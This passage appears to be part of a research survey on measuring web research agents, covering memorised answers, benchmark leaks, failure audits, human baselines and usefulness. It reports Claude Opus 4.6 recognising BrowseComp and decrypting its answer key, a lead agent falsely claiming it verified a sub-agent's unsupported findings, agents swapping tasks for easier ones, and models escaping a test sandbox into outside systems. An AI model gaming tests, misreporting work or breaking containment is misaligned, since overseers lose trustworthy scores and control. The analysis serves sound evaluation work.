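| A guess | Look in the trace for evidence that supports the answer | Some products hide their traces |
| A poor source that happened to be right | Compare the cited page with a more reliable source | The better source may have copied the poor one |
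| A published copy of the answer | Look for the question's wording in the pages the agent opened, then block those pages and run the task again | Other copies may be reworded or still within reach |

### Remembered answers

Bosse and colleagues gave each *Deep Research Bench* task to the models as a single prompt without tools. On Derive Number and Gather Evidence, the models were effectively unable to answer correctly from memory. But on Validate Claim they averaged 0.61, almost the same as the 0.62 for agents with the live web. The researchers don't know whether the models remembered the subjects or were good at judging which claims are plausible. The scoring formula, which scores noncommittal answers leniently, may also explain part of the result. A good score on Validate Claim is therefore weak evidence of skill at web research.

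Memory also accounts for many correct answers on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* gave each model four attempts at a question, with and without tools. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4% and 69.8%. DeepSeek gained far more from searching, although MiniMax's final score was higher.

*REDSearcher* (2026) argues that this gain measures search skill better than the final score does. But the gain is biased against models that already know many answers, because they have less room to improve. MiniMax gained 28.5 of a possible 55.5 points, or 51%. DeepSeek still comes out ahead, with 62% of its possible gain. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the questions MiniMax could not answer from memory may have been harder than average.

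A model can also rely on memory while it searches. Suppose an agent has to identify the invented novel *The Salt Ledger* from clues about its author and translator. If it searches for the title before any page has mentioned it, it is checking its own idea. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

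Guessing an answer and then checking it is a reasonable way to do research, and users may not care where a confirmed answer came from. But an agent that works this way may do much worse on subjects its model knows little about. Results on *LiveBrowseComp*, whose questions depend on obscure recent facts, suggest that this happens. No model solved more than 2% of the questions without tools, and models with tools scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort for both.

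Another test removed all the supporting documents from the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection but left the search tool working. The models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. That may be true, but it can also be sensible for an agent to abandon an answer it can't find support for. The remaining documents also included misleading ones that matched part of each question. The result shows that searching can make a model give up a correct answer, which is a different problem from failing to find one.

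### Guesses and lucky sources

On one task, Bosse and colleagues saw o3 run no searches, state that the necessary data was not available, and return a guess. A guess like this is easy to spot in a trace. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for finding the causes of agents' failures, has a category for answers that nothing in the trace supports, whether the model guessed or filled a gap from memory.

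Unsupported answers are harder to notice when the agent has done some research. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify an essay from clues about its author, who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The agent gave the correct title. But a sub-agent had reported finding all seven talks, although the trace contained no searches to support this and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The lead agent repeated the claim and falsely said it had verified everything.

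A program can do part of this check if people have marked the relevant documents, as they have for *BrowseComp-Plus*. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) reports evidence recall, the share of marked documents that an agent retrieved at any point in a run. If an agent answers correctly with an evidence recall of zero, it probably remembered the answer, guessed it, or found it in a document that nobody had marked. High recall doesn't prove that the answer came from the documents, since agents often ignore evidence they have retrieved.

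Checking whether an agent relied on an unreliable source that happened to be right means judging the source's reliability, as in the scoring of Find Number tasks in *Deep Research Bench*. Denying credit for a correct number from a poor source can be justified because an agent that trusts such sources will sooner or later copy a wrong number from one. Bosse and colleagues saw o3 accept a poor version of a statistic even though the task had asked for the best figure available and a much better source was second in its search results.

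A well-organised trace does not guarantee a correct answer either. *SearchAtlas* (2026) scores how coherently an agent's queries build on one another, and reports an audit of 100 runs in which this score did not match the correctness of the answer. In one run, an agent decided early that the clues pointed to the musician Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic. It collected information about them in an orderly way and got a high score, but its answer was wrong, and it had found facts that contradicted the question. Another agent sent a series of nearly identical queries and got a low score, though its answer was right. Trace scores can therefore supplement an answer key but not replace it.

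### Counting failures step by step

Reading hundreds of traces by hand takes too long, so Bosse and colleagues had a model do it. They first read many traces themselves and drew up a list of failures for each part of the agent's loop:

- In its thoughts, an agent might draw a wrong inference, trust a poor source, return to an approach that had already failed, or miss the point of the task.
- In its actions, it might invent information, repeat a tool call, use a tool incorrectly, or forget something it had already found.
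- In the observations that came back, a site might have blocked the agent, or the page might be missing or garbled.

The grader, o3, checked one step for one type of failure in each call. Checking a trace with 12 actions for three types of failure therefore took 36 calls. Bosse and colleagues found this much more accurate than showing o3 a whole trace and asking for a list of problems, which produced many false alarms and missed most of the real failures. But checking each step separately cost more than running the agents, so they checked only 16 to 32 traces for each of six models. They report only the three types of failure that o3 could identify reliably, all of them in actions.

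| Model (2025 or earlier) | Invented information | Repeated a tool call | Forgot information | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 11.5% | 4.1 |
| Mistral Small | 3.9% | 10.7% | 16.2% | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.9% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1.4% | 23.6% | 11.1% | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 1.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 14.4 |
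| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 1.1% | 19.8% | 9.0% | 10.5 |

The percentages are shares of steps. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of these models, forgot something useful in more than a third of its steps, for example by searching again for an article whose link it had already seen.

Bosse and colleagues then used a linear regression to predict task scores from the three failure rates. Forgetting was the best predictor, with a coefficient of −0.843 ($p = 0.014$), followed by invented information at −0.653 ($p = 0.055$) and repeated calls at −0.165 ($p = 0.626$). However, the difference between the first two coefficients is well within the margin of error. Together, the three rates explained only 9.3% of the variation in scores in the data used to fit the model, and 12.9% in separate test data. Most of the difference between good and bad runs came from something else, such as a poor plan or an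 early decision to stop.

The regression also can't show that forgetting lowers scores. A hard task may lead to both a low score and a long run, which gives the agent more to forget. Older models may forget more and also plan worse. In both cases, forgetting would correlate with low scores even if it had no effect on them. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a better test for future work, in which researchers would correct the mistake partway through a run and let the agent continue.

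Suppose an agent finds a link to the FDA's recall database at step 4 but, instead of opening it, searches for the database again at step 8. The tester keeps the first seven steps and replaces the eighth with one that opens the link. The tester then runs the agent 100 times from that corrected step and 100 times from just after the original mistake. If 45 of the corrected runs succeed and 25 of the others do, the mistake lowered the agent's success rate on this task by about 20 percentage points. The tester needs the second set of runs because the agent might also succeed after the mistake if given another chance.

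The corrected step must not give the agent any information it had not already found, or the test would measure the value of a hint. The test would work best on a frozen web, where both sets of runs get the same search results. Repeating the test for many mistakes and tasks would show which failures are worth fixing. A common failure may be harmless if agents usually recover from it.

### The right site and the wrong records

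Li and colleagues read 176 traces from *SGR-BENCH*, whose tasks use specialised data sites with filters. They gave each of the 156 failed runs one label, for the earliest mistake from which the agent did not recover, instead of counting failures at every step.

| Decisive mistake | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the wrong set of records | 37.2% | GPT-5.5 found the right water-quality portal but selected the wrong monitoring stations |
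| Applied the wrong criterion | 27.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro searched a complaints database for "medical bills OR doctors" instead of "medical OR doctor" |
| Replaced the task with an easier one | 10.3% | Claude Opus 4.7 gave a sub-agent a list of well-known papers when the task required an exhaustive search |
| Put the final answer together wrongly | 10.3% | An agent has the right data but sorts it incorrectly |
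| Misread a page | 7.7% | An agent takes a value from the wrong part of a table |
| Failed to connect its findings | 7.1% | Kimi K2.5 lost track of a clinical trial because the drug's name had changed |

Gemini changed the search terms slightly and got 2,311 complaints instead of 585. It then carried out the rest of the analysis as instructed, but every figure in its answer was wrong. Someone reading only the answer would see a complete table from the right official source.

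Li and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with setting up a site correctly rather than with finding it, because the first two categories account for 64.7% of failures. That share is probably a little too high, since the first category includes a run in which Seed 2.0 never used the reptile database's search form. It relied on search-engine snippets and opened only 2 of the 12 species pages it needed. The benchmark's designers also chose sites where the filters matter, so the same mistakes would be less common on ordinary web questions.

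The audit is most useful for showing that agents with similar scores can need different improvements. Searching the wrong records accounted for 15 of Seed 2.0's 20 failures but only 2 of Claude Opus 4.7's 18. Five of Claude's failures came from replacing the task with an easier one, often in its instructions to sub-agents. However, the audit labels only the earliest mistake in each run, which hides later ones. If a developer fixed an agent's use of filters, some runs would fail at the next step instead, so the fix would probably eliminate fewer than 65% of failures.

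### Answers that leaked onto the web

A model that has never seen a benchmark can still find the answers while taking the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured this by checking three Perplexity agents' search results for copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy with answers for about 3.4% of the questions. In one run, the agent worked out an answer, saw a different one in the copy, and gave the copy's answer instead.

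Questions with leaked answers could simply be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percentage points. The effect on an overall score is

$$\text{inflation} = \lambda\,(a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of questions with a leaked answer, $a_{\text{leak}}$ is the agent's accuracy on those questions with the leak, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ is what its accuracy on them would have been without it. With a $\lambda$ of 0.034 and a difference of 15 points, the score rises by about half a point. That is too little to make a weak agent look strong, but enough to change the order of two close ones.

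Hugging Face is only one place to find a leak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched for leaks anywhere on the web, using six sets of medical questions and an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, whose traces are fully visible. They distinguished three levels:

1. **A trace of the benchmark.** A program checked whether the address of a search result contained the name of the benchmark or belonged to a site that hosts datasets or exam questions.
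2. **The question.** A program found the longest passage that a page shared with the question and divided its length by that of the question. If a question has 400 characters and a page repeats 360 of them in a row, the overlap is 0.9.
3. **The answer.** A model grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether a page contained both the exact question and the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age did not count.

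People checked the third step on two benchmarks. On 160 questions from one, the grader found 83.3% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. On the other, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real, but people reviewed only the cases it had flagged, so the number it missed is unknown.

The next table shows how often the agent found a leaked answer, and how often its current answer was right just before and just after.

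| Benchmark (year) | Questions with a leaked answer | Right before the leak | Right after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (2022) | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical questions (2021) | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets (2025) | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA (2020) | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions (2025) | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA (2025) | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The jumps in accuracy exaggerate the benefit of leaked answers, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer, even though it might have reached the right one later without help. Comparing final answers gives a fairer estimate for MedMCQA. The agent was right on about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks raised its overall score by $0.243 \times 10 \approx 2.4$ points.

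Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that leaks can raise scores by up to 4%, citing 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those whose search results contained no trace of the benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found a leaked answer to only three of the questions. Even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong, copying the leaked answers could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference would have to come from weaker hints or differences in difficulty. Finding only a trace of the benchmark had no consistent effect on accuracy across the six sets.

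Leaks can also be common and make almost no difference to the score. Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so leaks could hardly have raised its score. To show whether leaks inflated a score, a count of them therefore has to be combined with a rerun, or at least with a score without tools.

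Most of this evidence comes from exam questions that many study sites have copied, so the rates probably don't apply to newer research tasks. But the problem extends beyond exams, since Kapoor and colleagues' logs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* show agents looking up the benchmark instead of solving the task.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered two of Claude Opus 4.6's published BrowseComp scores after a better detection program found that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists one score for a single agent and one for a team in which a lead agent delegated all the research to sub-agents.

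| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found by the new program | 3 | 11 |
| Share of the 1,266 problems | 0.24% | 0.87% |
| Original score | 83.97% | 86.81% |
| Correction | Marked all 3 as wrong | Blocked the leaks and ran the 11 problems again; 8 were still correct |
| Corrected score | 83.73% | 86.57% |

In two of the team's 11 cases, the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and got the answer from the benchmark's encrypted answer key. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) treats this as a threat to the reliability of AI testing in general. The two cases have almost no effect on the score, but they are a different kind of problem from finding a leaked answer by chance. A tester can block pages that contain leaked answers, but an agent that recognises the test can look for the answers deliberately and may find a route the tester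 never thought of.

Both scores fell by three problems, or 0.24 points, but Anthropic adjusted them differently. It reran the team's flagged problems and deducted only those the team could not solve without the leak, whereas it marked all the single agent's flagged problems wrong without rerunning them. If it had marked all the team's flagged problems wrong too, the team's score would have fallen to 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have shrunk from 2.8 points to 2.2. Rerunning is the better method because it estimates what the agent could do without the leak. Marking the answers wrong gives a lower limit and requires no new runs.

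The team's rate was 3.7 times the single agent's. Several sub-agents searching separately may open more pages and so have more chances to find a leak. But if both set-ups were equally likely to produce such cases, 14 cases would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. Anthropic describes the single agent's three cases as additional ones that its earlier program had missed, so the single agent's total may be higher.

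### Which remedies work against which problem

Testers can block known leaks, keep the tasks private, mark the data, write new questions or use a frozen copy of the web. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by the remedies that fail to stop them, which makes it easier to see which leaks each remedy misses.

A blocklist removes pages known to leak answers from the agent's search results and prevents the agent from opening them. It takes little work to set up and leaves the rest of the live web available, but testers have to update it as new copies of those pages appear. Blocking a large site such as GitHub also removes pages that an honest researcher might need. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check every trace for leaks, and had people review the cases it flagged. A better program later found three more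 cases, and the score changed from 53.1% to 53.0%. Blocklists work best when testers keep reading traces and add the leaks they find.

Keeping tasks private prevents developers from training on them and agents from finding them. But it doesn't help if the model was trained on the documents behind the questions, such as the published analyses used for some *Deep Research Bench* tasks. Private tasks can also leak during testing, because an agent sends some of a question's wording to a search company each time it searches for the answer. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread a benchmark too.

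Canary strings are unusual sequences of characters that designers put in a dataset so that AI developers can recognise it and leave it out of training. They work only if developers look for them and everyone who copies the data keeps them. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the canary string removed. A canary string also doesn't stop an agent from reading a page during the test, unless the search tool filters for it. Encrypting the answers offers some protection, but Han and colleagues suspected in 2025 that more capable agents would get around it, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so a few months later.

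Fresh questions are the best way to prevent models from answering from memory. Models without tools scored below 2% on *LiveBrowseComp* and below 11% on *EvoBrowseComp*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues automatically replace old questions with new ones. But a set of fresh questions becomes less effective as newer models come out, and the questions can leak as soon as they are published. Replacing them also makes scores from different years hard to compare.

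A frozen web can shut out leaked answers if the stored pages contain no copy of the benchmark and the agent can't reach anything else. But it doesn't stop a model from answering from memory, and the isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this might happen in a research test.

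For a benchmark of short answers, the strongest combination is probably fresh questions on a frozen web, with a no-tools run for every new model. Tasks that need the live web have to rely on blocklists and trace review instead. Leaks are hard to detect in commercial products that show only a report and its sources, because the leaked answer may be on a page that the report doesn't cite. Telling an agent not to look for the answers isn't enough, since the test would then depend on whether the agent obeys.

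Angulo and colleagues also point out that a benchmark's designers can't certify it as free of search-time leaks, because whether an agent finds one depends on the model, the tools and the day of the search. Each score therefore needs its own record of which pages the tester blocked, how many answers the review flagged, and whether the tester marked those answers as wrong or ran the tasks again.

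## What scores say about human skill and real work

Even a score free of luck and leaked answers can be hard to interpret. An agent that gets 60% might do better than most people on the same tasks or much worse, and the score alone doesn't show whether the agent would save an analyst time.

### Three human baselines

Three of the best-known benchmarks have a human score, but the people who took them worked under very different conditions.

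| Test | Who took it | Time | Tools | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GAIA* (2023) | Paid annotators in the US, most with a bachelor's degree | 7 to 18 minutes on average, depending on the level | Whatever the question needed, such as a browser, spreadsheet or code | 92% |
| BrowseComp (tested in 2026) | Annotators who had not written any of the questions | At least two hours before giving up | Web search only | 30% |
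| *Mind2Web 2* (2025) | Seven people who had passed two trial tasks | 18 minutes on average; they could give up after 30 minutes with no clear path, or after an hour of work | Ordinary web browser | 54% of tasks fully correct |

The 92% human score in *GAIA* comes from the two people who checked each question. Mialon and colleagues counted answers only to valid questions, meaning those where at least one of the two people matched the question writer's answer. This rule excluded any sound but difficult question that both people failed, and it kept the human score from falling below 50%. A score of 92% means that one of the two people was wrong on about 16% of the valid questions. The questions are clearly easy for careful people, but someone new to the test might score somewhat lower.

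*LiveBrowseComp* reports that the same human annotators solved 30% of BrowseComp's questions and 31% of its own. Its researchers wanted to show that their questions were no harder for people. The human score on BrowseComp is low partly because BrowseComp excludes questions that people can solve quickly.

For *Mind2Web 2*, three people attempted each of 30 tasks and visited an average of 110 web pages per task. OpenAI Deep Research took about 8 minutes per task and got 28% of tasks fully correct, compared with 54% for the people. Its average partial score was 0.54, compared with 0.79. Gou and colleagues describe this as 50–70% of human performance, with the lower figure based on fully correct tasks and the upper one on partial scores. The people's most common error was to break a condition stated in the task. For example, one person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as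 a US institution. On a task about news articles, every person overlooked some detail, while most of the agents read the conditions correctly.

On 83% of the tasks, at least one of the three people succeeded, so an agent could beat the average person on this test and still do worse than a team of three.

A model can score above humans on one benchmark and below them on another. In 2025, GPT-5 with live search correctly answered about 60% of BrowseComp questions, twice the human score. But in tests by Kapoor and colleagues, it correctly answered 62.8% of *GAIA* questions, compared with 92% for humans. BrowseComp favours an agent that can search without tiring and recall a great deal about obscure subjects. *GAIA* also includes images, audio files and puzzles, which were easy for people but often hard for the agents of the time.

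Human scores also depend on the time limit. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), a related test with images, gave people with PhD-level expertise up to 30 minutes per question. If the BrowseComp annotators had stopped after 30 minutes instead of two hours, they would probably have solved fewer questions, and every agent would have looked better by comparison. Specialists might have solved more, making the agents look worse, because someone who works with medical device recalls already knows which FDA database to open, while a general annotator has to find it.

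### The noise ceiling

Even an agent that did every task perfectly would not score 100%, because some stored answers are wrong and graders make mistakes. Its average score would be the *noise ceiling*. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong, and the grader rejects 10% of the answers that match a correct stored answer. A perfect agent would score about $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. An agent can score above the ceiling if it makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

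For *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse and colleagues guessed that the ceiling was around 0.8, because of errors, subjective judgements and the use of model graders. They thought that a smart generalist with plenty of time would reach it. The best agent of May 2025, which used o3, scored 0.51, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024, scored 0.27. If $c$ is the ceiling, the share of the gap that closed in that year is

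$$\frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{c - s_{\text{old}}} = \frac{0.51 - 0.27}{0.8 - 0.27} = \frac{0.24}{0.53} \approx 45\%.$$

The estimate depends on the guess.

| Noise ceiling | Gap in 2024 | Gap in 2025 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 38% |

The remaining gap between agents' scores and the ceiling is about twice as large with a ceiling of 0.9 as with 0.7, so the ceiling matters even more for judging how much agents can still improve.

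Luck adds about as much uncertainty. With a ceiling of 0.8, the share of the gap closed would be 36% if o3's true average were 0.05 below its score, and 55% if it were 0.05 above. The true average is more likely to be below the score, because o3 scored highest of several agents and the top scorer has usually been a little lucky. The same two models' frozen-web scores (0.46 and 0.23) give 40%. Bosse and colleagues call their estimate very crude, and after reading the agents' traces they thought 45% was slightly too high.

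FutureSearch's leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, has 169 tasks instead of the paper's 89, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.553, and o3 has 0.452. That difference is 29% of the gap between o3's score and the ceiling if the ceiling is still 0.8, or 41% if it is 0.7.

The top four entries on this leaderboard are within 0.013 of one another, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.502 at the same effort setting. Agents may be approaching a ceiling below 0.8, or a simple scaffold may no longer bring out what newer models can do. To find out, evaluators could have skilled researchers who didn't write the answers do the same tasks, and give their work to the same graders.

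### BrowseComp from 2025 to 2026

Models can quickly come to solve most of a test that was hard when it was written, as happened with BrowseComp. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve the questions. By August 2025, GPT-5 solved about 60% of them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% as a single agent and 86.6% as a team of agents. Anthropic had corrected both scores for leaked answers.

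These figures come from agents with different scaffolds and budgets. In May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* reported results for eleven models run in the same scaffold. Scores ranged from 51.4% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 77.3% for Seed 2.0, with GPT-5.4 at 72.1%. Unlike many commercial agents, the scaffold did not summarise earlier steps when a run became long, so these scores are probably below the models' best. Even the weakest model was well above the human score of 30%. Developers have since released stronger models, which leaves little room for scores to rise.

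Flawed questions account for much of the gap between current scores and a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 BrowseComp questions that had already passed a check and found errors in 10, or 5%. At that rate, about 63 of all 1,266 questions would have faulty answers. The Claude team missed 170 questions, so faulty answers could account for more than a third of its misses. An agent that scored 95% might have solved every sound question, and a lead of one or two points between such agents would be weak evidence that one is better at research.

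BrowseComp is nearly solved, so a high score no longer sets an agent apart, but the test still has uses. It can separate small, cheap models from strong ones, since the eleven models above differed by up to 26 points. It can also show which of two equally accurate agents needs fewer searches or less money, and which one succeeds every time instead of most of the time. A low score is still good evidence of a weakness, and a sudden ten-point drop in a new version of an agent can reveal a fault.

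### Finished work and unstated needs

In newer tests, agents must produce finished work instead of a short answer. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, by Gill and colleagues, agents research a topic on the live web and then build a document, spreadsheet or slide deck in Google's office programs. One task is to make a presentation for 12-year-olds on the history of video games. The title must be in large dark-orange letters, and each of the five sections needs a reliable source cited in the lower left and a picture on the right. The researchers estimate that an average task would take a person more than two hours.

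The best agent in this September 2026 paper was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running on Claude Opus 4.7. It passed 65% of the checks on an average task but passed every check on only 3 of the 110 tasks (2.7%). All three were text documents.

Part of the large gap between the two figures arises because an agent must pass every check to complete a task. A task has about 25 checks, so an agent that passed each one independently with the same probability would need a probability of 97% to complete even half of the tasks. This requirement also makes the noise ceiling much lower. If the grading program wrongly failed 5% of the checks on a perfect slide deck, the deck would pass all 25 only $0.95^{25} \approx 28\%$ of the time. The researchers' own reference solutions passed every check, but the researchers had used those solutions to debug the grading programs.

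Still, strict marking only partly explains the low score. One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its checks but was too visually messy to use. The agent was also weaker on layout and structure than on exact values, and it passed only about two-thirds of the checks on retrieved information. In an open-source scaffold, the same Claude model passed just 39% of all checks on average.

Gill and colleagues did not run a controlled human test, because having one person do each task would have cost about $5,000. One of the researchers completed every task while it was being built, so people can do the tasks. But nobody knows how often a typical office worker would pass every check.

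In *Everyday Bench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 77 requests such as choosing a product, planning a trip or finding a studio to rent. Any result that meets the stated conditions is acceptable. A model grader scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, and the agent passes if its weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in November 2026, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.5%). GPT-6.1 Sol passed 38, but with one run per task, that difference is too small to show which model is better. Across all 23 combinations of model and scaffold, agents passed 32.3% of the time.

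The main added demand here is to work out what the user needs but hasn't said. In one task, a user planning to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to tourists asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't look up whether the area allows such rentals. If it doesn't, the market is irrelevant. In another task, the user wanted official wage figures for software developers. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the figures also included software testers but didn't mention this in the table or summary it delivered.

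Across four high-scoring configurations examined together, the most common research fault was claiming more than the source supported. For example, when a bookstore asked for proven ways to gain newsletter subscribers, Claude Opus 5.5 suggested rewarding referrals with anything from a public mention to store credit. The page it cited supported only the public mention.

Most of these faults were small. The same four configurations lost points on 57% of the parts but still scored 4 out of 5 on 72% of those. A pass rate of 54.5% therefore doesn't mean the other work was worthless, and a slightly lower threshold would raise the pass rate.

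Correct answers can also become outdated before they are graded. When Huang, Wang and colleagues regraded the same saved outputs 30 days later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices, availability and other details on the cited pages had changed. Even a perfect agent would lose points this way, so grading has to follow soon after the run.

### Do rankings carry over?

A high rank on one test is better evidence that an agent will do well on untested work if it also predicts a high rank on other tests. *LiveBrowseComp* compared eleven models on three tests. Their order on BrowseComp had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their order on the Chinese version, but only 0.74 with their order on *LiveBrowseComp*, whose answers depend on recent facts. The paper concludes that rankings on older tests don't reliably predict how well a model searches when it can't rely on memory.

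That conclusion rests mostly on one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without that model, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.92 between the two tests, slightly higher than the correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. The other ten models ranked similarly on both tests, although all of them scored far lower on LiveBrowseComp.

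Tests agree less when they ask for different kinds of work. GPT-5.4 ranked first of eleven models on *LiveBrowseComp*, which asks puzzle-like questions, but last of 37 entries on FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard for *Deep Research Bench*, which sets analyst-style tasks. FutureSearch ran GPT-5.4 only at low effort, which may have lowered its score of 0.351. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.504 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.445, also at low effort, and GPT-5.4 had beaten both on *LiveBrowseComp*. Rank on puzzle-like questions can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for analyst-style tasks.

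Even on the same tasks, two grading methods can rank agents differently. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), from the phone maker OPPO, rewrote the tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* in more detail and added a checklist of three to five items for each. It graded 13 configurations both by comparison with a reference report and by the checklist. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, was only about 0.3. Tongyi DeepResearch came last on the comparison with reference reports and second on the checklist. The measures are meant to capture different qualities, so neither has to be wrong, but which agent is best depends heavily on which measure a buyer cares about.

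The same team sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports. More than 39% arose when the agent was writing, often because it made up professional-sounding content that no source supported. Another 32% involved finding, combining or checking evidence. Non-expert readers may not notice these faults, so popularity with users would also be an imperfect measure of usefulness. Expert judgment is imperfect too, since the two experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues agreed on which report was better only 55% of the time.

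Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing real use, because nobody knows the answers when the agents do their research. FutureSearch enters its forecasting system in contests on Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems predict the same events. The system scored higher than the third-placed human in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and higher than the second-placed human in a contest on financial markets later that year. These are strong results against people who chose to compete. However, they come from an elaborate system that combines several agents, and forecasting also takes skill with probabilities that a good researcher may lack.

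### From scores to jobs

Scores best support conclusions about a job when the tasks come from that job. An agent that does well on the *Deep Research Bench* tasks from FutureSearch's client work can do at least some of what those clients paid for. Scores have also risen on many tests that differ in designer and format, which would be unlikely if models had only learned how to do well on one test. Agents are also fast and cheap. On FutureSearch's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 takes an estimated three minutes and costs about 53 cents per task, while some of these tasks can take a person hours or days. A company could run the agent several times and still save money.

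One argument against treating scores as a measure of skill at real work is that designers need questions a grader can mark, so they leave out much of what an analyst does, such as persuading a client to ask a better question or deciding that a project isn't worth doing. In a test, somebody has already turned a vague problem into a clear request. The cabin example shows that strong agents can still fail when part of the problem remains unstated.

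Small error rates can also matter a great deal. Mialon and colleagues point out that a system with 1% errors and one with none may score almost the same on a benchmark, but only the second lets a company stop having a person check the work.

How much that checking costs can decide whether an agent is useful at all. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours by hand. With an agent, the person spends $c$ hours writing the request and checking the result, and has to redo the task from scratch if the result is no good. If the agent succeeds with probability $s$, the expected time is

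$$c + (1 - s)\,T,$$

which is less than $T$ only if $s > c/T$. Take a two-hour task and an agent that succeeds 55% of the time. If writing the request and checking the result take half an hour, the expected time is $0.5 + 0.45 \times 2 = 1.4$ hours, and the agent saves 36 minutes. If the person has to open every source and this takes 1.2 hours in total, the expected time is 2.1 hours, and doing the task by hand would be quicker.

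The agent's score is the same in both cases. The real saving could be larger, because a person can often reuse parts of a failed draft, or smaller, because the person may miss an error and pass it on. A benchmark score estimates $s$ for the benchmark's tasks, but it does not estimate $c$ or the consequences of an undetected error.

A field study could directly measure how agents affect the speed and accuracy of real work. Analysts would bring their own requests, and researchers would randomly choose which ones they handled with an agent. The researchers would record the total time spent on each request, including checking and repairs. Experts would then look for errors in the finished work without knowing whether the analyst had used an agent. The researchers could also run the same agents on the usual benchmarks to see which scores, if any, predict the time saved and the errors that remain.
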